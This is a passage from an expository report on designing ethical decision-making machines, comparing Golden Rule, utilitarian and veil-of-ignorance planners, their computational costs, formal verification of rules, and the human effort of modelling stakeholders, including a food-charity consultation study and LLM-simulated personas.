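In the lane simulation with an added accident risk, this threshold was 0.50, so in at least one state every action left some driver at least half a point worse off. An engineer can find that state and ask why. Since the points in this model measure waiting time, the engineer might also ask how many steps of waiting should count as equal to one accident.

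The utilitarian test always returns a policy, so it can't give this warning. If harm to a driver in an unavoidable accident lowered the totals for both ALLOW and CONTINUE by 500 points, the difference between them wouldn't change, and neither would the car's choice. An engineer would have to look at the totals themselves to see that something was wrong.

However, the Golden Rule's warning is easy to suppress. In the simulation with the accident risk, raising the tolerance to 0.50 produces a policy that always chooses CONTINUE, as the car would with no ethics. The warning also doesn't identify its cause. The situation may really be dangerous, the tolerance may be too strict, or a value may be wrong, as in the smart home.

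Kolker and colleagues treat the possibility of having no moral solution as a drawback. Their planner instead looks for the policy least likely to lead to an outcome for which someone could fairly criticize the decision. They test it on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. If he waits two hours for his next supply, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he takes his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, each of them has a 25 per cent chance of dying. A test that forbids any serious risk of death rules out both options, even though Hal must choose one.

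A machine that is already running is in Hal's position, since a car in traffic can't stop to wait for a new ethical model. A refusal is more useful at the design stage, when there is time to reconsider. A designer could use both methods by having the planner report that no policy passes and also supply the least bad one for emergencies.

### Looking for the assumption

An explicit model lets people inspect an assumption, but someone still has to find it. Nashed and colleagues themselves remark that many poor assumptions come to light only when people build working systems. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for checking sets of rules and found that careful reading is often not enough.

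In nine case studies, including care robots and self-driving cars, small teams wrote 233 rules for how a system should behave. Team members met to review and agree on the rules, then ran a tool that translates them into logic and checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy them all. For example, one rule might require a robot to keep a deaf patient company after a fall, while another forbids this once the robot has called for support. The tool detects that both rules can apply at once. In total, the rules contained 62 issues, including conflicts, redundant rules and rules too weak to prevent a stated concern.

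The study shows that agreed rules can still contain faults, and that a designer can use formal checks without a list of stakeholders and their value functions. But the tool can't supply a concern that nobody has stated. The eight people who acted as stakeholders were co-authors of the paper: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They provided the norms, and none took part as a patient whom a robot would dress.

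Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that a designer can verify. One is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. They cite a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They used model checking, which examines every possible run of a system, and tried every way of ranking two or three tasks under the laws. The robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work as proving that a machine selects the most ethical plan according to a specified policy. Such a proof doesn't show that the policy is right. It would not have exposed the smart home's problem, since a program that applied double effect correctly would refuse to evacuate.

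The other kind of property concerns particular scenarios in which people already know what the machine should do. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing and can choose from an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. But the designers had decided in advance which harms each landing would cause, so the check could not reveal that someone might drive onto the road.

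The obvious test for the smart home is that a fire should always lead to an evacuation. Dennis and colleagues proved this for the versions of Juno that used utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, across all combinations of the contexts in their model. When such a proof fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a situation in which the property doesn't hold. But the evacuation property requires only that the house attempt an evacuation, so a house that ordered everyone out in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody could find the door.

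Another method compares a machine's choices in dilemmas with an ethicist's, and the machine passes if enough of them match. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls this an ethical Turing test. As with any scenario test, the result depends on which dilemmas the testers choose. A tester who put an ambulance at the lane closure could discover in a single run that the model treats it like any other car. But a model checker could examine every state of the lane and find nothing wrong unless someone had first specified that the car should let ambulances through.

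## What each added stakeholder costs in computation

Once a designer has listed and modelled the stakeholders, a planner turns those models into limits on what the machine may do. Nashed and colleagues bounded the number of operations this takes for each of their three moral tests, so a designer can work out how much computation one more stakeholder adds. Adding a stakeholder takes fairly little computation, describing each one in more detail takes much more, and modelling how they react to one another soon becomes impossible.

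### Counting the operations

Let A be the number of actions, S the number of states the machine can be in, M the number of parties and K the number of states each party can be in. Most of the computation goes into Nextᵢ(s, a), the welfare that party i can expect after action a. This is a sum with one term for every combination of the party's present state, the machine's next state and the party's next state, which makes K × S × K = SK² terms. Each term multiplies three probabilities and a value, which Nashed and colleagues count as three operations. The party's present expected value, Nowᵢ(s), has only K terms.

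The Golden Rule test compares the two values for every action, machine state and party, which makes A·S·M comparisons. With a few extra steps for each comparison, the bound is

A·S·M·(K + 3SK² + 4)

Act utilitarianism has only A·S comparisons, one for each action in each state. But each of them needs the total welfare after every available action, so the bound is

A·S·(3AMSK² + 3)

The veil of ignorance predicts nothing. It goes through every pairing of a machine state with a party's state, checks whether the two match, and compares two values that the planner already has. With h for the number of hidden factors, the bound is

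S·M·K·(h + 2)

Suppose the machine has 2 actions and 100 states, there are 4 parties with 100 states each, and the veil hides one factor. A single value of Next then has a million terms and takes 3 million operations. The Golden Rule makes 800 comparisons, so its total is about 2.4 billion operations. Act utilitarianism makes 200 comparisons at 24 million operations each, about 4.8 billion in total. The veil of ignorance needs 120,000. (By definition, that test compares the factors *outside* the veil, which are four of the five in the lane example. Counting those instead gives 240,000, still a tiny number beside the other two.)

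The utilitarian test appears to need twice as much computation as the Golden Rule only because its bound assumes the planner may calculate the same values repeatedly. Both tests use the same 800 values of Next. A program that calculated each value once and stored it would need about 2.4 billion operations for either test. The measured times fit this explanation, since the curves for the two tests coincided.

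### Detail costs more than headcount

Doubling one quantity at a time shows what drives the cost.

| Change to the example | Golden Rule | Act utilitarianism | Veil of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 billion | 4.8 billion | 120,000 |
| Twice as many parties | 4.8 billion | 9.6 billion | 240,000 |
| Twice as many states per party | 9.6 billion | 19.2 billion | 240,000 |
| Twice as many machine states | 9.6 billion | 19.2 billion | 240,000 |
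| Twice as many actions | 4.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 120,000 |

Doubling the number of parties doubles every count. Doubling the number of states per party roughly quadruples the first two counts, because the sum covers every pairing of a party's state before the action with its state afterwards.

Adding one yes-or-no detail to a party's model, such as whether a cyclist has seen the car, doubles that party's states. Adding three such details for each of the four parties multiplies the computation needed for the Golden Rule test by about 64. With the same amount of computation, the designer could keep the simpler model and list 256 parties. If computation is the only consideration, an engineer who needs to save time should therefore simplify the models before dropping anyone from the list. Nashed and colleagues mention both shortcuts and warn that either may make the system perform worse.

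Models fitted to individuals will also differ in size. Nashed and colleagues suggest using the average number of states per party in the formulas. That is correct for the veil of ignorance, but it understates the computation needed for the other two tests, which depends on the square of each party's number of states. Suppose three motorists have 20 states each and a cyclist has 340. The average is still 100, but the Golden Rule bound rises from 2.4 billion to about 7 billion, and the cyclist accounts for 99 per cent of it.

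Adding a stakeholder can also make the model of every other stakeholder more detailed. In the lane simulation, each vehicle's state includes how many cars have yet to merge in each lane. With two cars per lane, a vehicle has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 possible states. With seven per lane, it has 2 × 2 × 7 × 8 × 8 = 1,792. Going from 4 vehicles to 14 therefore raises the Golden Rule bound from about 640 million operations to about 870 trillion, a factor of more than a million. Only a factor of 3.5 comes from the number of vehicles, and the rest comes from the increase in possible states per vehicle.

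Suppose a designer adds a pedestrian to the four-party example as a fifth party and gives the machine's own state a factor for whether a pedestrian is present. The number of machine states doubles from 100 to 200, and the Golden Rule bound rises fivefold to 12 billion operations. Without that factor, the bound would rise by only a quarter, but the machine could not behave differently when a pedestrian was there.

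### Why the planner ran faster than the bounds suggest

A computer performing a billion of these operations per second would need ten days to complete 870 trillion. Nashed and colleagues solved lane problems of that size, with 14 vehicles and over 1,700 states each, in well under the time the bounds predict. They produced policies in under a second for problems with four parties and about 100 states each.

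They attribute the gap to sparse transitions, meaning most probabilities in the sum are zero. For example, a car that merges can't send the driver behind it to the back of the other queue. The planner can skip every term that contains a probability known to be zero. Suppose that, in any given machine state, a party could be in only 20 of its 100 states, an action could lead to 3 machine states, and each of those could move the party to 2 new states. Next then has 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 terms instead of a million, and the whole Golden Rule calculation takes about 300,000 operations instead of 2.4 billion.

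Sparsity also keeps memory use manageable. A complete table for one party's impact function has an entry for every combination of two machine states and two party states. That is 100 million entries in the small example and would be about 10 trillion in the 14-vehicle problem. A designer would instead write the function as a short rule, such as "when the car merges, every vehicle behind it moves up one place".

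The savings depend on the designer knowing what can't happen. The uninformative functions in the ablation study contain no zeros, so the planner could skip a term only if another probability in it was zero, for example because the machine itself couldn't make that move. If both of a party's functions were uninformative in the example above, Next would have 100 × 3 × 100 = 30,000 terms instead of 120. A designer who doesn't know where cyclists might be has to spread the probability over many states, each of which adds computation.

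Rounding small probabilities down to zero would save time, but it would also remove a 1 per cent chance that someone is trapped under the car. The Golden Rule test can keep the car still only if the sum includes that chance.

### When parties react to one another

The bounds rise in proportion to the number of parties. Yet Nashed and colleagues also note that the computation needed to follow such principles can in some cases grow exponentially with the size of the moral community. Judging by how they set up the models, the bounds probably apply when the planner models each party separately, while the exponential growth appears when it has to consider all the parties together, as in joint planning.

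If the machine and each of four parties have 100 states, separate models contain 500 states in total. A joint model needs a state for every combination, which makes 100⁵, or 10 billion. Adding a fifth party raises the first number to 600 and multiplies the second by 100. For 14 vehicles with 1,700 states each, the number of combinations is

1,700¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴⁵

A computer checking a billion billion combinations per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years to get through them all. Many are impossible, since two cars can't both be first in the same lane, but removing even 99.9999 per cent of the total would leave about 10³⁹.

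Separate models need less computation because they ignore what the parties do to each other. A designer worried about one interaction, say between a motorist and a cyclist, could model just those two people as a single party with 100 × 100 = 10,000 states. But the computation grows with the square of the number of states, so the Golden Rule bound for the pair would rise from 1.2 billion operations to 6 trillion, 5,000 times as many. Sparse transitions would reduce this, perhaps by a lot, if the two people could affect each other in only a few ways.

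The paper mentions another kind of exponential growth that doesn't depend on the size of the community. Under the veil of ignorance, every hidden yes-or-no factor doubles the number of pairs of states whose values have to be close. The planner still examines the same number of pairs, so the calculation hardly slows down. But more of the pairs impose constraints, so it is more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

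### Results that seem to disagree

Computer scientists also classify problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with the size of the input, regardless of the machine used. Several researchers have applied this approach to ethics, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius) describes two studies of how much computation ethical evaluation takes. Reynolds (2005) found that evaluating actions takes exponential time in the worst case under both consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and deontology, which judges them by duties. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) found that two kinds of duty-based test for a plan take only linear time, while the utilitarian test is "PSPACE-complete". *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) adds that Lindner and colleagues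 classed tests based on avoiding harm as "co-NP-complete".

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) classified general planning problems for a single agent by computational complexity. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) did the same for several agents with different information. The table explains the classes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

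| Class | What it means | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear time | Twice the input takes about twice the time | Checking a plan against duties |
| P | Time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size | Planning by one agent that sees the whole situation |
| co-NP | One counterexample quickly proves a "no", but ruling out all counterexamples may take exponential time | Checking a plan against harm-avoidance principles |
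| PSPACE | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but the time may be exponential | Checking a plan against utilitarianism; planning by one agent that sees only part of the situation |
| EXPTIME | Time grows exponentially at worst | Evaluating an action under either theory, according to Reynolds |
| NEXP | Even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time | Planning for several agents that each see something different |

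Stenseke and Balkenius describe the findings of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues as conflicting. The findings on utilitarianism are compatible, because a computer can solve any PSPACE problem in exponential time. Those on duties do conflict, perhaps because the studies addressed different questions. To check a finished plan against a list of forbidden actions, a program only has to read through the plan once. To check it on utilitarian grounds, the program also has to establish whether another plan would have turned out better, which can mean searching through all the alternatives. Much of the advantage of duties disappears if the program has to find an acceptable plan itself.

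The bounds from Nashed and colleagues are also compatible with the PSPACE result, because the two papers measure the input differently. Nashed and colleagues count states, and their utilitarian test needs computation bounded by a fixed power of that count. Lindner and colleagues use a planning language that describes a situation by its factors, and twenty yes-or-no factors produce more than a million states. A calculation bounded by a fixed power of the number of states can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of factors the designer writes down.

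None of these results shows that a long list of stakeholders is enough to make a problem intractable. Stenseke considers an agent that scores each action on several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and adds up the scores. With n actions and i values, it needs about n × i evaluations. If each stakeholder's welfare counts as one value, 10 actions and 14 stakeholders require 140 evaluations, and a fifteenth stakeholder adds 10 more.

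Computation becomes a problem when the agent can combine actions. Four actions make 15 possible combinations, or 64 if the order matters. Ten actions make 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 if the order matters. Removing a stakeholder from the model would do little to help a planner that had to compare nearly ten million plans.

Stenseke's count also leaves out the computation needed to work out an action's consequences, which is hard too. In a Bayesian network, a common way to represent causes and probabilities, calculating the probability of an event, even approximately, is in general at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. The bounds from Nashed and colleagues also leave this out, because the designer supplies the impact functions in advance. If the machine had to infer from its own observations how a merge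 affects a cyclist, that inference could take more computation than all the sums that follow.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he qualifies this conclusion. A problem that is hard in general can be easy when the input is small, and some hard problems become manageable when they have a convenient structure, such as sparse transitions. He also notes that a machine could accept an approximate answer if someone decided how far from the best it may be. The utilitarian test accepts any action within 2 points of the best total, but this tolerance doesn't reduce the computation because the planner still has to find the best total first.

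### Separate knowledge

Bernstein and colleagues found that planning for several agents is hardest when each has different information. In one of their examples, two robots push a box together and can't communicate all the time. Each robot has to act on what its own sensors have detected, and a planner must choose both robots' strategies in advance. This problem is NEXP-complete with two agents, and adding more does not move it to a higher class. They also proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for three or more agents when their combined observations would reveal the whole situation.

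Their proof of that second result shows how little the number of agents matters. They took a two-agent problem and added a third agent that observes everything but has only one action, which has no effect. Together the three agents have complete information, yet the problem is exactly as hard as before, because the two whose actions matter still don't have it.

PSPACE problems are widely believed to have no polynomial-time solution, but these problems are known to have none. Solving them most likely takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

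The result applies to agents that share a goal and follow strategies chosen for them. It would be relevant to a fleet of driverless cars that couldn't share all their sensor data. But a car's planner only has to predict a cyclist's strategy, not choose it, so listing cyclists as stakeholders doesn't by itself make the result apply to the car's problem.

### Milliseconds on a laptop

The planner by Kolker and colleagues treats the welfare of Hal, who needs insulin, and that of his neighbour Carla as separate considerations and doesn't add them up. To test its speed, the researchers expanded the story to 20 steps of ten minutes each, with 286 combinations of state and time. They ran each version five times on a 2020 MacBook Air.

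| What the planner considered | Average run time |
|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, ranked equally | 52 ms |
| Hal and Carla, with Carla ranked first | 53 ms |
| Hal and Carla, with Hal ranked first | 66 ms |
| Hal and Carla, ranked equally with a rule against stealing | 70 ms |
| Hal and a rule that allows stealing with compensation, both ranked above Carla | 77 ms |

Kolker and colleagues see a trend towards longer run times as the number of considerations rises. The rule against stealing added about 18 milliseconds. But ranking Hal first added 14 milliseconds without any new consideration, so the number of considerations explains only part of the variation. The search covered the same 243 combinations of state and time with or without the extra rule, so the time the rule added must have come from more work at each combination or from comparing the finished policies.

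This planner can discard a policy only if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. Suppose three policies are worth (5, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 2) to Hal and Carla. The third is worse than the second for both of them, so the planner drops it. If the designer adds another neighbour who does best under the third policy, the planner has to keep all three. Adding stakeholders therefore tends to leave more policies to compare.

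The planner then compares the surviving policies by going through each one's possible histories. With two possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, one policy can have more than a million histories. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

### Planning in advance and planning in traffic

These planners compute a policy before the machine acts, so a designer could let the calculation run overnight. The machine then only has to look up the action for its current state, which takes almost no time. This works as long as the machine meets only the situations in its model. If a fifth vehicle appears on a road modelled for four, the planner has to compute a new policy.

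Separate models reduce the computation this update needs. In the four-party example, a program that had stored the existing values would have to calculate only the new party's, which takes about 600 million operations before any reduction from sparsity. It could also run each party's calculations on a different processor, so adding parties would require more hardware but not more time. Extra processors help much less with joint planning, where one new party with 100 states would require 100 times as many processors.

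A car can also compare a limited set of paths as it drives, instead of computing a full policy. Suppose it does so ten times a second and estimates the risk to 20 road users at 30 moments along each of 200 paths. That makes 120,000 estimates in a tenth of a second, so each must take less than a microsecond. A twenty-first road user adds 6,000 estimates, or 5 per cent. If the car also considered how each pair of the original 20 road users might affect each other, the 190 pairs would add 1.14 million estimates.

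### Simulated stakeholders

With a language model, computation is measured in calls to the model and in tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. If a designer asks the model to speak for each stakeholder once, without showing it the other answers, it needs one call per stakeholder, so 12 stakeholders need 12 calls. This corresponds to modelling each party separately.

A debate takes more computation because each simulated stakeholder has to read the others' replies. Suppose there are three rounds, each reply is 300 tokens long, and each stakeholder reads all the replies from earlier rounds.

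| Stakeholders | Calls | Tokens of earlier replies to read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8,100 |
| 12 | 36 | 129,600 |

Quadrupling the number of stakeholders quadruples the number of calls but multiplies the amount of text to be read by sixteen. The calls within a round can run at the same time, so the longer list mostly costs the designer more money and adds only slightly to the wait.

Computation still grows much more slowly than in joint planning, even though the simulated stakeholders react to one another. This is because a debate follows a single course of events, while a joint planner covers every combination of states. A cyclist's objection may come up in one run of the debate and not in the next. Designers could repeat the debate to see which objections recur, but 20 runs would take 20 times as much computation as one.

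### Whether the ethics is the expensive part

Stenseke and Balkenius raise an objection to this counting. The time a real machine spends on ethical calculation may be insignificant compared with the resources needed to train it and run its sensors. A self-driving car with specialized sensors and vast amounts of training data might settle a question about collision priorities with trivial computation. They suggest that the computation required may depend so heavily on how engineers build a machine that no general results are possible.

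The objection is convincing for separate models. If a car uses a trillion operations to interpret its sensor data for each decision, the full Golden Rule bound for four parties would add about 0.24 per cent, and a sparse version far less. The fatal crash in Tempe had nothing to do with slow ethical reasoning. The one-second delay built into that car's software was longer than the time Nashed and colleagues needed to plan for four parties.

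The computation needed for joint planning, however, eventually exceeds any fixed amount as parties are added. If each party has 100 possible states, the machine and five other parties have a trillion combinations, as many as the operations in the imagined sensor budget. Adding two more parties raises the number to 10,000 trillion.

Some of the work of perception also comes from the list itself. If the designer adds whether a pedestrian is using a white cane, the car has to detect white canes, and engineers have to train it on examples of people who use them. Collecting those examples could take months, while a computer may need only a fraction of a second to handle the extra detail, which doubles the number of states in the model of the pedestrian.

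## The modelling work each stakeholder adds

Before a planner can use a list of stakeholders, someone has to model each one. Nashed and colleagues expect explicit lists to put a "substantially higher burden" on engineers, but they don't measure it. We can still count what one more party requires under their definitions.

### A hundred million entries

To add a party to the Golden Rule or utilitarian test, an engineer has to supply four things. Suppose the machine and the party have 100 states each.

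| Item | Question it answers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| States | What situations can the party be in? | 100 |
| Value function | How good is each situation for the party? | 100 |
| Correspondence function | Given the machine's state, which state is the party in? | 100² = 10,000 |
| Impact function | How does each move by the machine change the party's state? | 100⁴ = 100 million |

At one entry per second, the engineer would finish the value function in under two minutes and the correspondence function in under three hours. The impact function would take about 14 years of eight-hour working days.

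Engineers write short rules to generate the entries in such a table, like the merging rule in the previous section, instead of filling them in by hand. All the vehicles in the lane simulation share one model, so adding another motorist takes almost no extra work, while adding a cyclist requires new states, values and rules. The engineer's work therefore depends more on how many kinds of stakeholder there are than on how many individuals.

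Each rule adds an assumption. Suppose an engineer writes that a cyclist beside the car brakes when the car merges. If the car can merge from 10 of its states, with one possible result each time, and the cyclist can be beside it in 5 states, this rule sets 50 rows of 100 probabilities. If some cyclists swerve instead, all 50 rows are wrong in the same way. However, a reviewer can read and question a one-sentence rule, which nobody could do with 5,000 separate numbers.

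Value functions need simplifying too. Nashed and colleagues list what their automated meal planner might have to consider for the person eating: nutrition, allergies, religious restrictions, taste, sentimental value, cost, and how easy the ingredients are to get and to prepare. If each factor is either satisfactory or not, there are 256 kinds of meal to evaluate. An engineer could instead give each factor a weight and add them up, which takes only eight numbers. But then a cheap, tasty, traditional meal that the person is allergic to might outscore a safe one.

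According to Nashed and colleagues in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, designers of ethical models seldom have data for the task, so they write down what they believe about the world. They choose state factors largely by instinct and rarely publish their reasons. Nashed and colleagues knew of no research on how people design and develop such models, so there is little basis for estimating hours per stakeholder.

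Testing also takes time, because many faults appear only when the machine runs in the real world. Nashed and colleagues describe real-world testing as expensive, slow and often unsafe. A cheaper check is to calculate how likely the policy is to reach a particular bad outcome. But someone has to list the bad outcomes for each stakeholder, and people have poor intuitions about how likely such events should be.

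### What the driving study timed

The user study by Svegliato and colleagues did time engineers, who averaged 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with an edited reward, but on a much smaller job. The participants knew about Markov decision processes but had no experience in ethics. They received a finished planning model of a car driving to an office and had to make the car obey two requirements:

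- It must never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic.
- It may drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average.

With duties, every policy committed exactly the one violation the second requirement allows. With edited rewards, some policies committed more violations and arrived sooner than they should have, while others were needlessly slow.

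A participant could have met the requirements with four numbers: a penalty of 1 for each of the two lesser violations, a very large penalty for the serious one, and a tolerance of 1. Nobody had to work out who was affected, ask pedestrians what they wanted or predict what the car would do to them. The 24 minutes covered only expressing requirements that someone else had already settled, so multiplying them by the number of stakeholders would not give the time needed to model a moral community.

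### A year with a food charity

Finding out what people want can take much longer. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year on it for *WeBuildAI*, working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organization to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day. Twenty per cent of the organizations received 70 per cent of the donations, partly because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more fairly without sending volunteers on long drives.

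The researchers recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organizations. They used earlier interviews to choose eight factors for the algorithm, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and how long ago the organization last received food. Each participant then built a model of how they would weigh these factors.

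| Stage | What participants did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Chose between two possible recipients, 40 to 50 times | 1 hour |
| Session 2 | Wrote a scoring rule and tried it on a few pairs | About 1 hour |
| Retraining (13 participants) | Compared another 50 to 100 pairs | Their own time |
| Before session 3 | Compared 50 new pairs, to test both models | Their own time |
| Session 3 | Saw where the two models differed and chose one | 60 to 90 minutes |
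| Session 4 | Tried the finished tool and gave an interview | About 1 hour |

Someone who completed every stage therefore made between 140 and 200 comparisons and spent at least four hours in sessions.

The comparisons trained a simple statistical model. It gives a recipient with factors x the utility

U(x) = β · x

where β contains one weight per factor. The model treats each answer as a noisy comparison of two utilities, and the computer finds the weights that best fit the participant's answers. For the 14 participants with complete figures, these learned models predicted the new answers correctly 83 per cent of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time. For one volunteer the learned model managed only 56 per cent, while her own rule reached 80.

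Of the 15 participants who chose between their two models, ten preferred the learned one. One man kept his handwritten rule although it was less accurate (76 per cent against 90), because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than individual cases. The method also affected what people seemed to want. One staff member prioritised poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but practical matters such as travel time when she compared pairs. An engineer who asked her only once would have recorded only one of these priorities as her preference.

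For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations. Lee and colleagues combine the rankings with the Borda rule, under which an organization in position k out of m receives m − k points. If one model ranks three organizations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b comes first. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

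The votes were weighted. Nearly all the participants thought the charity's staff should have the most influence, and on average they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each group's share was split evenly among its members, so one staff member had about five times the influence of one recipient organization.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

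| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Poorer areas received more food, and the drives were slightly shorter. But this was a simulation, and the comparison was with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm the researchers had designed without consulting anyone. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poor areas. Every participant favoured poorer areas, and a sensible developer might have guessed that preference without asking them.

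Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned through consultation that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the service worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. The 23 models therefore represent norm sources, and the stakeholders with perhaps the most at risk had no model. The models also describe how participants thought food should be allocated, not how an allocation would affect anyone's welfare. An engineer using the Golden Rule test would still have to write value functions and impact functions after that year.

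### What consultation asks of people

The researchers paid participants $10 an hour, but eight of the 23, including four of the six donors, dropped out after one or two sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. Their models stayed in the vote, so some people's influence on every future donation is based on about an hour of answers.

The charity's records listed 380 eligible recipient organizations. If each had given four hours, that would have been 1,520 hours, mostly from staff at food pantries and shelters who had other work to do. Consulting eight took far less time but left out 98 per cent of the organizations. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers continually seek feedback from stakeholders in as many situations as possible, which would add to the burden every year.

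The burden also affects who takes part. Lee and colleagues note that volunteers need a car and free time, and that clients may not have regular access to email or a phone. Almost all the study's participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a background survey had at least a bachelor's degree. A developer who recruits whoever is willing will tend to hear from people with free time.

### Meetings or crowds

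Learning what people in the affected communities value takes considerable effort. Nashed and colleagues still recommend meeting these communities, because automated systems already operate in places that are more socially and culturally varied than the AI research community. They suggest that the discussions could be led by social scientists, who know the concepts that people may want the model to include.

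The crowdsourced data they consider too general include results from Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked the public whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Lee and colleagues similarly find it hard to turn answers to hypothetical dilemmas into a working algorithm. They describe software that set school start times in Boston and was meant to reduce racial disparities. The city dropped it after local opposition, because the designers had overlooked constraints that mattered to the people affected.

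But a survey can be general only if its questions are general. The participants in Pittsburgh also answered short questions in a web application, many of them in their own time. Their answers were useful because the questions used factors from interviews with people who knew the service. A developer could hold a few meetings to find the right questions and then ask them of a crowd.

A larger group is also less likely to be unrepresentative by chance. If half of all volunteers care most about short drives, there is an 11 per cent chance that a random group of six will include at most one who does. The 15 people who finished the Pittsburgh study gave at least 60 hours in total, enough time for 360 people to take a ten-minute survey.

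Some machines have no community of stakeholders to invite. A driverless car passes thousands of strangers, so a survey of the city's cyclists may represent the cyclists among them better than a meeting with a cycling club would. An engineer couldn't learn from either how cyclists move when a car merges, so someone has to observe them on the road to build the impact function.

### Language models as stand-ins

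A language model can play the role of any stakeholder a designer describes and answer 200 comparisons in minutes. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) notes that participatory methods often take a lot of resources and are hard to scale, whereas language models can produce personas (fictional users) in large numbers. It also cites evidence that these personas often rely on stereotypes and lack the emotional detail of personas written by people.

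Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested the problem in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). Their studies used four language models and 3,200 people, and covered 16 demographic identities. They found that the models can misportray a group by giving answers unlike its members' own, and flatten it by making its members seem more alike than they are. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can treat that identity as if it determined what a person thinks. The four models are old, but Wang and colleagues argue that the faults come from how developers train language models, so newer ones trained in the same way may share them.

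Flattening is especially dangerous under the Golden Rule. Suppose a new kind of kerb doesn't affect half of all wheelchair users but takes 6 points from the other half. If one simulated user with the average loss of 3 points represents them all, the kerb would pass a test that allows losses of up to 4, and the engineer would never learn that the loss to half the group should have blocked the change.

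Later work doesn't settle how often the substitutes fail. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes mixed findings, with some studies reporting that simulated answers match human ones and others reporting systematic errors. Designers can improve a simulation by basing it on real people, but that brings back much of the labour. According to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), one team based its simulated people on two-hour interviews with a thousand participants, or about 2,000 hours of interviews. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds personas from real respondents' earlier survey answers and tests them on later answers from the same people. It treats the personas as tools that work under certain conditions, not as general replacements. A designer still needs some human answers to know whether those conditions hold.

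Language models look more useful for preparing a consultation than for replacing one. *UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated respondents to find survey questions that different groups might interpret differently, before real people answer them. That could save participants from wasting an hour on a badly worded comparison. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool for designing interfaces for people who think and perceive in different ways, uses a language model to draft explicit, editable rules about how someone might use the interface, and does not present the draft as anyone's testimony. A designer could draft a cyclist's value function in a similar way, then ask actual cyclists what is wrong with it.

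Correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing, but people may accept what they see, as the students did with incomplete fault trees. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that simulated personas, like the suggestion tools described earlier, can help policymakers anticipate objections and identify people who would experience a proposal differently. But it calls the result "technocratic ventriloquism" unless the people represented can correct the simulation and contest how much weight it gives them.

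### When a model changes

Stakeholders change their minds, and engineers find mistakes, so somebody has to maintain the models. This is easier under the Golden Rule because each party has separate checks, so an engineer can add or remove a cyclist without rewriting the checks for motorists.

In a utilitarian sum, every stakeholder's model affects the total. An engineer who corrects the cyclist's values by 2 points must recheck every state where the correction could change which actions pass. A new party also needs an exchange rate with everyone already on the list. The Borda vote has a similar weakness, since removing the second of the two voters in the example would change the winner from b to a.

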